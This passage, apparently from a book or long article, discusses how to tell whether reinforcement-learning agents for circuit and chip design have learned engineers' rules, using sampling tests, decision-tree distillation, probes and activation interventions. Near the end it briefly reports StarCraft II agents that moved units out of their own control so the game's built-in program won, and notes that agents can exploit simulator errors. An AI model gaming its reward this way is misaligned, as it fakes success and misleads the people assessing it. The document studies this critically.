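| 3 in 100 | 3% | 95% | nearly 100% |
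| 1 in 2 | 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A policy that is right 3 times in 10,000 therefore succeeds about 95% of the time when it gets 10,000 tries. With that many tries, a policy that is right half the time looks the same as one that is right 3% of the time. (The formula assumes that the program recognises a good candidate when it has one. Errors in the neural simulator would lower the success rates.)

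To separate intuition from search, a team would compare one design from the policy, the best of K designs from the policy, and the best of K random designs on the same specifications. If the single design is nearly as good as the best of K from the policy, the policy has something like intuition. If the single design is poor but the best of K policy designs clearly beats the best of K random ones, training has taught the agent where to search. That could make the search a hundred times shorter, but we wouldn't say that an engineer who needed several dozen attempts per filter had much intuition. If K random designs do as well as K from the policy, the search explains the success.

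For Alpha-RF, the first two parts need almost no new work. The probability p is roughly the share of the 10,000 candidates that meet the specification, and the program has already scored all of them. Producing and scoring one candidate takes about 0.8 seconds. The training method rewards randomness, so a single random draw may understate the policy's ability. It would be fair to test the policy's most probable design as well. Only the third part would need a new run, with random layouts.

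### Why a few test points fit many rules

Even a clean response test produces a limited number of answers, and more than one rule will fit them. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in 1982 with an example set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and you believe that by "plus" you have always meant addition. A sceptic suggests that you meant "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the sums you have done are consistent with both rules.

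Kripke asked what fact about a person could make it true that they meant plus. One reply is that the person was disposed to give the sum. But nobody is disposed to add numbers too large to take in, so the sceptic can define a new quus that differs from addition only for those numbers.

Someone testing a design agent only needs a rule that predicts its choices across the limited range of specifications it accepts, whatever we think about meaning. But with few data points, several rules can fit. Alpha-RF's two reported resonator counts, 2 for a −15 dB target and 4 for −20 dB, fit the engineers' rule, but they also fit "use 4 if the target is −20 dB or stricter, and otherwise 2", and even "always use an even number".

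Adding points at random is a slow way to choose between such rules. It is better to write down the candidates and test where they disagree. One candidate for Alpha-RF is a simple lookup, in which the number of resonators depends only on the rejection target. Another is the filter designer's calculation, in which it also depends on the bandwidth. The reward checks rejection 5% beyond the edge of the band. For a narrow filter that is far away compared with the width of the band, while for a wide filter it is close, so the wide filter needs steeper edges. The Chebyshev formula with 1 dB of ripple gives these minimum numbers of resonators:

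| Relative bandwidth | −20 dB target | −30 dB target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.10, so 3 | 2.76, so 3 |
| 20% | 3.85, so 4 | 5.06, so 6 |

At −20 dB the two candidates are hard to tell apart, because the calculation gives 3 and 4. At −30 dB it gives 3 and 6, whereas an agent with a lookup would use the same number for both filters. The test should also set a loose limit on loss, such as −6 dB. Resonators lose more signal in narrow filters, so an agent that was only avoiding loss would also use fewer there.

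If the agent went from 3 to 6, that would rule out the lookup. Other rules would still fit the data, including quus-like ones that change at some untested point. The edges of the training range are the natural place to look for those.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

*Distillation* takes the opposite approach. Instead of testing rules that people have thought of, researchers train a simple, readable model to imitate the policy and then read the rules off the copy. The usual choice is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. To distil Alpha-RF's choice of resonators, one could draw 100,000 specifications, label each with the number the policy finds most probable, and fit a tree to the labels. One branch might then read: rejection stricter than −24 dB, bandwidth above 12%, use 5 resonators. (This branch is invented.)

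Step-by-step agents need more care, because a small mistake by the tree leads to a circuit the agent would never have produced, and the tree has no examples of what to do there. An algorithm called DAgger deals with this in rounds. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe how it works:

- the agent acts, and the program records the situations it meets and its actions;
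- the program fits a tree to these records;
- the tree acts, and the program records what the agent would have done in each situation the tree reaches;
- the program adds these records to the old ones, fits a new tree, and repeats.

VIPER, the best-known algorithm for distilling policies into trees, dates from 2018 and adds a weight to each situation s:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s, and the second term is what it can expect after the worst available action. Situations in which a mistake would be costly therefore count for more. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 small policies with these methods. In their control and robot tasks, copies trained only on situations the agent itself had visited did worse than copies trained with DAgger. On simple control tasks the copies almost always matched the agent, but on simulated robots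 and Atari games they fell short on average.

MoËT, a later modification of VIPER, imitates the agent more closely and earns more reward, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) adapts VIPER to agents that do not estimate Q by weighting each situation according to the gap between the agent's two highest-scoring actions. The same study fits trees to one task twice, once with object positions relative to the agent and once with absolute coordinates. A tree can only test the quantities it is given, so its rules partly reflect how the researcher chose to describe the task.

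*Fidelity* measures how well the copy matches the original. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) defines it as

fidelity = test situations with the same action / all test situations.

A tree can also be too large to read. The trees in that study have about 1,800 questions each at a depth of 15. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a tree with only 99 questions. It copies an agent that switches connections in a power grid, and its first question is which connection one particular grid element has. The tree chose the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations and one of the agent's top three in 99.9%. The first figure is the better test, because a tree that often picks the agent's second choice has not quite captured the agent's rule. A much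 larger model made of 100 trees matched the preferred action only 63.3% of the time, so a larger model does not always copy the agent more accurately.

High fidelity can also mislead, because it is an average over the test situations. Suppose a tree never uses more than five resonators, and only 4% of the test specifications lead the agent to use six or seven. The tree could reach 96% fidelity and still be wrong about every filter with very strict rejection, which is where the resonator rule matters most.

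*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example from balancing a pole on a cart. On recorded situations, the tree's actions closely matched those of the original network. But when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between strong pushes in opposite directions. The pole stayed up but swung back and forth between two angles, whereas the network had held it nearly still.

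A high reward does not show that a decision tree closely copies its agent. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), most trees scored about as well as the agents they were meant to copy, but in a simulated moon landing the tree did much better than its agent. That tree can't have copied the agent's behaviour closely, even if its own rules were good.

Small mistakes cannot accumulate in an agent like Alpha-RF, which takes a single step. The team would still need to report fidelity separately for strict targets, wide bands and other regions where a rule might change, and to check the tree's splits with the response test. Even a tree that passed would describe only which outputs go with which inputs, and the network might compute those outputs differently.

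### A sizing agent that seemed to tune like an engineer

Cao, Benosman and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge-Infused Deep Learning for Automated Analog/Radio-Frequency Circuit Parameter Optimization*, compared an agent with human designers based on the order in which it met its targets. One of their two circuits was an operational amplifier with 15 adjustable parameters. At each step, the agent raises or lowers each parameter by one small unit, or leaves it unchanged. Its network takes as input the performance figures and a graph of the circuit, with devices as nodes and connections as edges.

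In the published example, the targets were a gain of 350, a bandwidth of 18 MHz, a phase margin of 55° (a safety margin against oscillation) and a power consumption of 4 milliwatts. The agent reached the gain target at step 14 and then worked on phase margin and bandwidth. Cao and colleagues call this "an interesting phenomenon" because the agent did not keep improving the gain once it had met the target. They describe the agent's many small adjustments as human-like.

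The reward may be a sufficient explanation. For each target it adds

min(0, (achieved − target) / (achieved + target)),

which is zero once the design meets the target. Raising the gain from 350 to 500 would earn nothing, while a phase margin of 45° would still cost (45 − 55)/(45 + 55), or 0.10, at every step. The team capped the reward at zero specifically to avoid over-optimising. An agent that had learned to maximise this reward would turn to the unmet targets with or without anything resembling an engineer's judgement. Wang and colleagues' 2018 agent, which cut power only after meeting its hard requirements, raised the same doubt.

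The order may also depend on the starting circuit. Each parameter moves one unit per step, so the first target the agent reaches may simply be the one that needs the smallest parameter changes. Running the agent from several starting circuits would test this. To test how the agent responds to a new specification, the team could freeze the amplifier at step 14, raise the gain target to 450 and see whether the policy goes back to increasing gain. If it did, the agent would have a stable disposition to work on whichever target is unmet. The team would have to train a second agent, with a reward that keeps increasing as gain rises above the target, to find out whether that disposition comes from the cap.

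The team tried targets from outside the training range and published one example per circuit. The amplifier test was milder than it appears, because only the phase margin (65°, against at most 60° in training) and the bandwidth (26 MHz, against at most 25 MHz) were more demanding than the training targets. The gain target, 225, was lower than any in training and so easier to meet, and the power target was within the training range. The other circuit, a radio-frequency power amplifier, had to reach an efficiency of 69% after training on targets of 50% to 60%. The agent reached this target in 49 steps, compared with 11 in an example from within the training range, so its learned adjustments still led towards the goal, but much less directly.

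Across 200 familiar specifications, the best version of the agent succeeded 99% of the time and needed about 21 steps for the operational amplifier. The team also tested a network that had learned from examples to output all the parameters in one step, and it succeeded 79% of the time. The step-by-step agent is clearly better at producing working circuits, but the one-step network gives more evidence of design intuition. Nobody reported how good the agent's circuits were after its first step, but they are very unlikely to have been good because each parameter can move only one unit per step.

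### Design tools that state their reasons

Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on people to explain how they make judgments. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first could not describe how. Researchers identified the cues by going through specific cases with the nurses, and some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature.

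Most circuit-designing agents output only numbers, so any explanation has to come from another program. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent into a decision tree and has a language model explain the agent's behaviour from the tree. Such an explanation can't be more faithful to the agent than the tree is.

Tools built on language models, by contrast, produce reasons as they work. In Ahmadzadeh, Chen and Gielen's *AnaFlow* (2025), one language-model agent reviews the simulation results and writes advice, and another changes the transistor sizes. In one example, the first agent wrote that longer transistors had raised the gain from 402 to 607 but reduced the current at the output, so the output voltage changed too slowly. It advised strengthening the output transistors. The advice is sound engineering but not a discovery, since language models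 train on text that includes circuit theory.

Ahmadzadeh and colleagues did not test whether the stated reason caused the choice, and in some cases it plainly did not. When the agents get stuck, they can call a conventional optimiser, and with one of the language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the optimiser ran 250 of the 282 full simulations for a two-stage amplifier. In another published example, the optimiser had set every transistor to the same short length, and the reviewer then said that this sacrificed gain for speed and stability. That may be true of the circuit, but it was not why the optimiser set those lengths.

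Where the language model does choose the sizes, the split between reviewer and sizing agent lets researchers test directly whether the written reasons affect the design. They could leave the simulation results unchanged, replace the reviewer's advice with advice to adjust a different transistor, and see which transistor the sizing agent changes. The reasons affect the design if the agent follows the altered advice, but not if it makes the same change as before.

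## Finding rules inside the agent's network

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished fitting a rule from being guided by one. Behaviour *fits* a rule if the rule describes it correctly, as a law of physics describes a falling stone, but a rule *guides* behaviour only if it is among the causes of that behaviour. Quine was writing about grammar, where several sets of rules can describe exactly the same sentences. He asked what evidence could show that speakers follow one set rather than another when they can't state any of them.

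For Quine, people guided by a rule know it and can state it. That standard is too strict for a network that outputs ten numbers. Unlike linguists studying speakers, however, researchers can read every internal value of a network, change one, and run the same input again. They can therefore apply a weaker standard, under which some state inside the network must represent the quantity in the rule, and changing that state must change the choice as the rule predicts. The response tests described earlier can show only that the network's choices fit the rule.

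### Reading a quantity from the activations

For any input, each unit in a network outputs a number, its *activation*. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity y from the activations at one layer, while the network itself stays fixed. *Linear probes* are the simplest kind, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, gives their general form:

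ŷ = g(W h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights W and the offset b. The function g turns scores into probabilities if y is a category, and leaves the result unchanged if y is a number. Suppose a layer has three activations, 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, and a probe has learned the weights 0, 2 and −1 and an offset of 1. Its prediction is 0 + 3 + 0.4 + 1 = 4.4. If such predictions are accurate on inputs the probe was not trained on, the quantity can be read from that layer.

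The best-known study of this kind in reinforcement learning is on chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in its network, which has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and computed the value of each concept in each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose scoring formula has separate terms for matters like king safety. The team trained a separate probe for every concept, layer and stage of training, and scored those for numerical concepts by

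r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an r² of 0. After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes of the tenth and later layers predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. Many concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

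The network computes everything from the board, so it adds no new information, but it can rearrange the information so that a simple model can read it. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their probes with probes that read the board directly. They also found that a concept can become easier or harder to read from layer to layer. A threat of immediate checkmate became easier to read all the way through the network, while the balance of pieces was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read later. The later layers may have used that balance and then discarded it, so a probe on the last layer alone would have missed it.

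In twelve positions, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was far too favourable to White, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures because its search follows them to the end, but AlphaZero's network does because its search stops at a fixed depth. The network therefore contains something close, but not identical, to Stockfish's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues point out that probing can't show whether a network represents a concept or something that usually accompanies it.

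Researchers can also look for concepts that people do not yet have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activations without naming them in advance, then tested whether four top grandmasters could understand and apply them after studying example positions. In circuit design, this approach might find useful rules that engineers lack. It is less suited to checking whether an agent has learned an expert's rule, because in that case the researcher already knows what to look for.

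### When the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe can compute a quantity that the network itself never computed. This happened in a mild form in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which examined three networks for the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. Placement programs that shorten wires face a related problem. All three networks build a trip one point at a time. Two of them, AM and POMO, learned by reinforcement learning, and the third, LEHD, learned from solved examples.

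The team tested whether a probe could read the distance between two points from the network's activations. One version of the probe could only add up activations, while the other could also use their products. The table gives r² for trips through 20 points.

| Where the probe reads | Sums only | With products |
|---|---|---|
| AM, before its main layers | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| AM, after its encoder | 0.25 | 0.93 |
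| POMO, after its encoder | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| LEHD, last layer | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The activations in the first row are little more than the points' coordinates, yet the probe with products reaches 0.71. The square of a distance is a sum of products of coordinates, so a probe that has those products can approximate the distance with little help from the network. Most of POMO's 0.79 was therefore available before its network had done anything, and that score alone doesn't show that the network had learned about distances.

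Zhang and colleagues got a different result in a second test, which checked whether a probe could pick out the connections in the best trip in cases where going to the nearest point would be a mistake. Both versions of the probe did no better than guessing when applied before the main layers. After those layers, the probes with products ranked a correct connection above a wrong one 83% to 86% of the time. The networks must therefore have worked out most of the answer themselves, though the sums-only probes did less well on AM and POMO, at 76%.

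In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a general remedy in their work on language models. They train the same kind of probe on a *control task*, which is equally complicated but meaningless to the network, and subtract the control score from the real one. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*. If a probe is right 95% of the time on the real task and 90% on the control, the 95% mostly reflects the probe's own ability to learn the task.

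In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used this method on an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of pieces. They tested nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the *bridge*, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. For the control, the team shuffled the cells of the board at random, using the same shuffle for every board. The shuffled boards contain the same information as the originals, but no bridges or other patterns that matter in Hex.

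The probes were selective for most of the patterns, but not for two that involve *ladders*, rows of forced moves along an edge. Probes detected these two easily, but almost as easily on scrambled boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest that these patterns can occur in so few places that a probe can learn them by itself.

However, the agent was not trained on scrambled boards, so its activations on them may be less orderly in general. Selectivity could therefore overstate what the network has learned about a particular pattern. Probing an untrained copy of the network on normal boards would be a useful second control.

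### When a readable quantity is not used

Even a selective probe shows only that a quantity is present in the network. The network may have computed it as a by-product or for a purpose other than the choice in question. Lovering and colleagues therefore also tested whether the agent used the patterns. For each pattern, they built 100 boards on which the opponent attacks it and only the right reply wins. By the end of training, the agent could win with all the patterns that help a player connect.

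The agent did less well with *dead cells*, empty cells that can no longer affect who wins. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. The probes for these patterns were also less accurate. A wasted move doesn't change the result if the game is already decided, so the agent had little reason to learn to avoid dead cells. An agent may therefore not learn every textbook rule that people value.

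The agent's play usually improved before the patterns could be read from its network. AlphaZero combines its network with a tree search, and the search apparently found the right replies first. Training then pushed the network to imitate the search. Until the network learned the patterns, the agent as a whole used patterns that its network did not yet represent.

Lovering and colleagues say they did not test for cause and effect. For instance, they did not show that failing to represent a bridge on a given board leads the agent to misplay it. Also, in each of their tests the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent could do well on many of them by following a rule like "block the chain", without knowing the separate patterns.

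Researchers can address this gap with an *intervention*, in which they change an activation, leave the input alone, and observe what the agent does. The clearest example in reinforcement learning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent had learned to plan even though it had no built-in means of predicting the consequences of its moves.

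The board has 8 by 8 squares, and each layer of the agent's network keeps 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either answer could also be "never". A probe for one square has only 160 weights, and these probes did far better than probes given the board itself.

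Each answer k has its own list of 32 weights, w_k. To make the network represent the answer k at a given square, the team added that list to the square's activations g:

g′ = g + w_k.

They then built 200 puzzles in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted how often the agent solved the puzzle using the long route. As a control, they added random lists of similar size.

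| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights (%) | Agent's route, random (%) | Box's route, probe weights (%) | Box's route, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random changes work more often than one might expect, and their results vary widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, the average success rate over five sets of random weights is 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have worked in more than two-thirds of the puzzles. Because there are only two routes, disturbing the squares of the short one may often be enough to send the agent the other way. The result for the box's route at layer 3 is the most convincing, because random changes hardly ever worked there and the probe's weights worked four-fifths of the time.

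Other work on Sokoban agents supports the conclusion. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a representation that predicted an agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Certain activations represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a particular square. The network's weights build these pushes into plans step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a plan meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another plan can replace it. This analysis goes further than a probe because it identifies the weights that extend and erase plans, as well as the state they act on.

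### Good results from different rules

The travelling salesman networks show why good results are a poor guide to what happens inside a network. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) intervened on the activations of the three networks that Zhang and colleagues had earlier probed.

Probes were first trained to predict which point each network would choose at later steps. The probes predicted LEHD's choice two steps ahead with about 80% accuracy and recovered some information about its choices up to four or five steps ahead. For AM and POMO, accuracy dropped sharply after the next step.

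To test whether LEHD uses this information, the team took the network's second choice for the next point and worked out the trip that would follow from it. They strengthened the activations for the points two to five steps along that trip, without changing those for the first or second choice. LEHD's preference shifted towards the second choice. Neither random changes of the same size nor changes to points much further along had this effect. The activations for later points therefore influence the current choice, as planning ahead requires.

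The two networks trained by reinforcement learning work differently. POMO sweeps clockwise around its starting point and AM sweeps anticlockwise, and both swing repeatedly between the outer and inner points. The direction is arbitrary, because a round trip is equally long either way. When Askari and colleagues replaced the activations for the starting point with those of a point on the opposite side, LEHD visited many of the remaining points in reverse order, while POMO kept 96% of its original sequence.

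The sweep works reasonably well on evenly scattered points, like those the networks trained on, but on clustered points it causes needless jumps between clusters. When the team retrained POMO on clustered points, the network swept within each cluster before moving to the next. The rule it learned therefore depended on its training examples, and a filter agent's rules may likewise depend on the range from which the program draws specifications.

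Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on an agent that sizes analog circuits or places macros. This is less certain for agents that design quantum or photonic circuits. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues describe the policies of sizing agents as black boxes and consider this a major obstacle to the agents' use in industry, because designers hesitate to trust a choice that nobody can explain.

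### Choosing what to probe in a filter agent

The missing experiment would take little compute on Alpha-RF because it needs only the policy network and no simulations, but choosing what to read from the network is difficult.

Centre frequency would be a poor choice. It is one of the five numbers the network receives, so a probe would find it in any network that had not thrown it away. The same goes for the rejection target. The number of resonators the agent chooses, N, is no better. Tran and colleagues compute the six scores for N as

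ℓ = W_N h,

where h is the list of features in the network's last shared layer. This is itself a linear probe, so another linear probe on h could read the agent's choice almost perfectly whatever rule the network followed. Askari and colleagues saw the same effect when all three of their networks scored nearly 100% on the very next point.

A better target is the *required order*, the unrounded number of resonators needed to meet the specification, calculated using the Chebyshev formula with 1 dB of ripple. It is neither an input nor an output, and a designer who follows the resonator rule has to estimate it somehow.

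Even this quantity is easier to read than it looks. Suppose the target below the band stays at −10 dB, so that only the one above it matters, and suppose the program draws that target and the bandwidth uniformly from their training ranges. The best formula of the form

required order ≈ a + b × rejection + c × bandwidth

then has an r² of about 0.96. A probe could reach that score on a network that merely passed its inputs along, so an r² of 0.95 would be no evidence at all that the network had computed the required order.

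The useful information is in the remaining 4%. Most of that 4% arises because stricter rejection takes more additional resonators in a wide filter than in a narrow one. Going from −20 to −30 dB adds 0.66 to the required order at a bandwidth of 5%, but 1.21 at 20%. The team should subtract the simple formula's prediction from the required order and test whether a probe can read the remainder. It should run the same test on an untrained copy of the network, because even layers with random weights mix their inputs in ways that can help a probe.

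### Shifting the required order

If the probe succeeds, the next step is to change the network's estimate of the required order while leaving the specification alone. Response tests can't do this, because the required order follows from the bandwidth and the rejection targets, and changing it from outside means changing at least one of them. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in chess, where removing one feature from a position often forces a change in another.

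For a probe with weights w, the change to the activations is

h′ = h + α w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This raises the probe's reading by exactly α, so α = 1 corresponds to one more resonator. Askari and colleagues scaled their interventions in the same way. The team should make the change in an earlier layer than the last one. In the last layer, its effect on the scores for N is simply α W_N w / ‖w‖², and any direction that happens to be correlated with N would produce an effect.

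The team could test the request with a 15% bandwidth and a −20 dB target, setting a loose limit on loss. The required order is 3.37, so a designer would use four resonators. If the agent rounds up too, raising the reading by 0.3 should leave N at 4, because 3.67 also rounds up to 4. Raising it by 0.9 should change N to 5. The agent may switch at a different value because its reward trades rejection against loss. The team can find that value beforehand by tightening the rejection target in small steps and noting the required order at which N changes. The intervention should then change N at about the same reading, whereas an unrelated disturbance would be unlikely to match it.

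The team should also repeat the test at several bandwidths, because the probe may have found the rejection target instead of the required order. If the shift represents required order, it should add the same number of resonators, on average, to narrow and wide filters. If it represents a stricter rejection target, it should add about half as many at 5% bandwidth as at 20%.

The other outputs are a further check. The requested frequency has not changed, so the resonator length should stay nearly the same, but the openings may have to change to suit the new number of resonators. For comparison, the team would also add random changes of the same size. It would use many more sets of these than the five in the Sokoban study, because those five varied so much.

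### What the possible results would mean

The claim about Alpha-RF would be best supported if a shift changed N at the predicted reading, by similar amounts in narrow and wide filters, and had little effect on the length. We could then say that the network represents the required order and that this representation guides its choice. The network would still not meet Quine's stricter condition of being able to state the rule.

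If N increased but the length and everything else also changed, the probe would probably have found something broader, such as a general state for demanding requests. The shift might also have pushed the activations outside their normal range, where the network's output means little. McGrath and colleagues warn about this risk. To reduce it, the team could keep the shifts no larger than the differences between real specifications, or copy the activations from one real specification into another.

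If the team can read the required order from the network but shifting it doesn't change N, that would suggest the order is a by-product, although later layers could also have computed it again. Alpha-RF's network is a *residual* network, in which each block adds its result to a copy of what it received, so the original specification may still be available to those layers after the shift. The team would have to repeat the shift at each layer before concluding that the network doesn't use the order.

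If no probe can read the required order, the network may still represent it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. It may also choose N by a shortcut that works well enough to earn its reward, possibly the simple formula with the r² of 0.96. An agent that used this formula would add resonators for stricter rejection and for wider bands, as an engineer would, but would combine the two requirements slightly incorrectly.

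The network might also contain many local rules instead of a general one. For example, one group of units could handle narrow filters with strict targets and another could handle wide filters with lenient ones. Together they might choose the right N everywhere in the training range. Both kinds of request can need the same number of resonators. A 5% filter with a −30 dB target has a required order of 2.76, and a 15% filter with a −15 dB target has one of 2.83, so each needs three.

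To detect local rules, the team could train a probe only on filters with bandwidths above 12% and test it on those below 8%. It could then shift the activations for narrow filters along the direction the probe learned from wide ones. If the agent uses one general rule, the probe should also work on narrow filters, and the shift should affect them as it does wide ones. If it uses local rules, separate probes trained on each bandwidth range would work well within that range, but shifting the narrow filters' activations along the wide filters' direction would do little or have the wrong effect.

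The difference between a general rule and a collection of local rules is a matter of degree. A network with two regions is close to having a general rule, while one with forty is closer to a lookup table. The difference matters most for specifications outside the training range, such as a bandwidth of 25%, where a general rule might still work but no local rule applies.

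## When good designs come from something other than a learned rule

A network with many local rules still produces its good designs by using something it learned, but not every successful agent does. *Coincidental performance* is success caused by something other than the rule credited to the agent. For example, a team may credit its filter agent with the resonator rule when the policy chooses the number of resonators almost at random and test-time sampling picks out the good filters. An agent that exploits errors in its neural simulator is a more serious problem, because its filters may fail when built.

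Coincidental performance can be consistent, because its real cause can work every time while conditions stay the same. Repeating a test therefore won't expose that cause. Exposing it requires changing the condition the suspected cause depends on.

### Agreement with experts on familiar chips

Much of what placement engineers know, such as how to avoid awkward notches and wasted gaps between macros, is hard to put into a formula. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the need for one by learning a reward from finished layouts. They obtained 50 layouts, made with a human expert's help, for the chips ariane133 and superblue1. A finished layout doesn't show the order in which the expert placed the macros, so the team assumed an order and turned each layout into a series of moves.

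From these moves they trained two kinds of *reward model*, a network that gives a score r to any proposed move. One kind learned from preferences. Each of its training examples pairs the expert's position for a macro with a random legal position, and training increases

log σ(r(expert's position) − r(random position)),

where σ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The other kind learned from demonstrations. It looks for a reward under which the expert's moves earn more than those of a policy trained on that same reward.

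The team tested reward models by mixing the expert's position with several random legal ones at each step and counting how often the model scored the expert's position highest. They also tested the simple reward from MaskPlace, an earlier placement agent that was rewarded for keeping the wires between macros short. The column for a random model shows roughly the result expected by chance.

| Chip | Random model | Wirelength reward | Trained on demonstrations | Trained on preferences |
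|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (training chip) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| superblue1 (training chip) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ariane136 (new, similar to ariane133) | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| superblue18 (new, unlike superblue1) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The preference-trained model picked the expert's move every time on superblue1, its training chip, but did no better than chance on superblue18, which was new to it. The training task may have encouraged memorisation, because a model can tell an expert's position from a random one on a single chip just by learning roughly where each macro goes. The demonstration-trained model was less accurate on its training chip but kept about half of that accuracy on the new one.

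Testing on a new chip will not expose the problem if the chip resembles the old one. If the team had tested only ariane136, whose macros are similar in size and number to those of ariane133, the preference-trained model would have appeared to generalise almost perfectly.

The wirelength reward contains no expert knowledge, yet it matched the experts' choices 54% of the time on ariane133, apparently because short wires and expert judgement often lead to the same position there. On superblue1 it matched them 12% of the time. Anyone who looked only at ariane133 might have credited an agent trained for short wires with considerable expertise.

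All these figures concern reward models, which score moves but don't make them. Chen and colleagues then trained placement policies on each reward, all with the same network design. They kept the reward models unchanged for new chips.

| Chip and measure | Wirelength reward | Demonstration reward | Preference reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superblue1, routed wirelength (m) | 139.40 | 121.52 | 132.80 | 108.49 |
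| superblue1, total timing shortfall (100,000 ns) | 3.15 | 1.72 | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| superblue18, routed wirelength (m) | 63.79 | 62.92 | 59.95 | not given |
| superblue18, total timing shortfall (100,000 ns) | 1.04 | 0.31 | 0.23 | not given |

On superblue18, the policy trained on the preference reward beat the wirelength policy on all six published measures and the demonstration policy on four. Its reward model had ranked the expert's moves no better than chance on that chip, so agreement with the expert's individual moves can't explain its success. The model may have learned a coarse preference, such as keeping macros out of the middle, which improves a layout without often ranking the expert's exact position first. Or the wirelength policy may be easy to beat on this chip. DREAMPlace, a conventional placement program that learned nothing from these layouts, beat the preference policy on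 five of the six.

The team could separate these explanations by training a policy on the random reward model. If that policy also beat the wirelength policy on superblue18, the expert layouts would have contributed little to the result.

Across all seven new chips from the same benchmark, the demonstration reward produced better average ranks than the preference reward on five of six measures, as the accuracies would suggest. The preference policies were also erratic. On superblue5, for example, the slowest signal path missed its deadline by 284 nanoseconds under the preference policy, compared with 169 under the wirelength policy. On five new chips from the other benchmark, including ariane136, the preference policies ranked worse than the wirelength policies on three of five measures and tied with them on a fourth.

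High accuracy didn't guarantee good layouts either. On ariane133, the preference-trained model matched the expert's moves far more often than the demonstration-trained one, but its policy produced longer wires, worse timing and three times as many violations of the factory's layout rules. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They report only one result per policy and chip, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

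### Did learning produce AlphaChip's scores?

Sometimes another program produces the good results. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2019 case in which researchers trained agents to command army units in the video game StarCraft II. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the games, they found that the agents had moved their units outside the area where the agents had control, and the game's built-in program then took over and won the battles.

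Most placement agents also share their task with conventional software. In AlphaChip, which Google researchers published in *Nature* in 2021, one program first groups the standard cells into clusters. The agent places the macros one at a time, another program places the clusters, and the agent receives the negative of a *proxy cost*:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

The independent tests described below use these weights. The developers claimed to produce layouts as good as or better than human ones in under six hours. The dispute that followed is broad, but several of its experiments bear on whether learning produced the scores.

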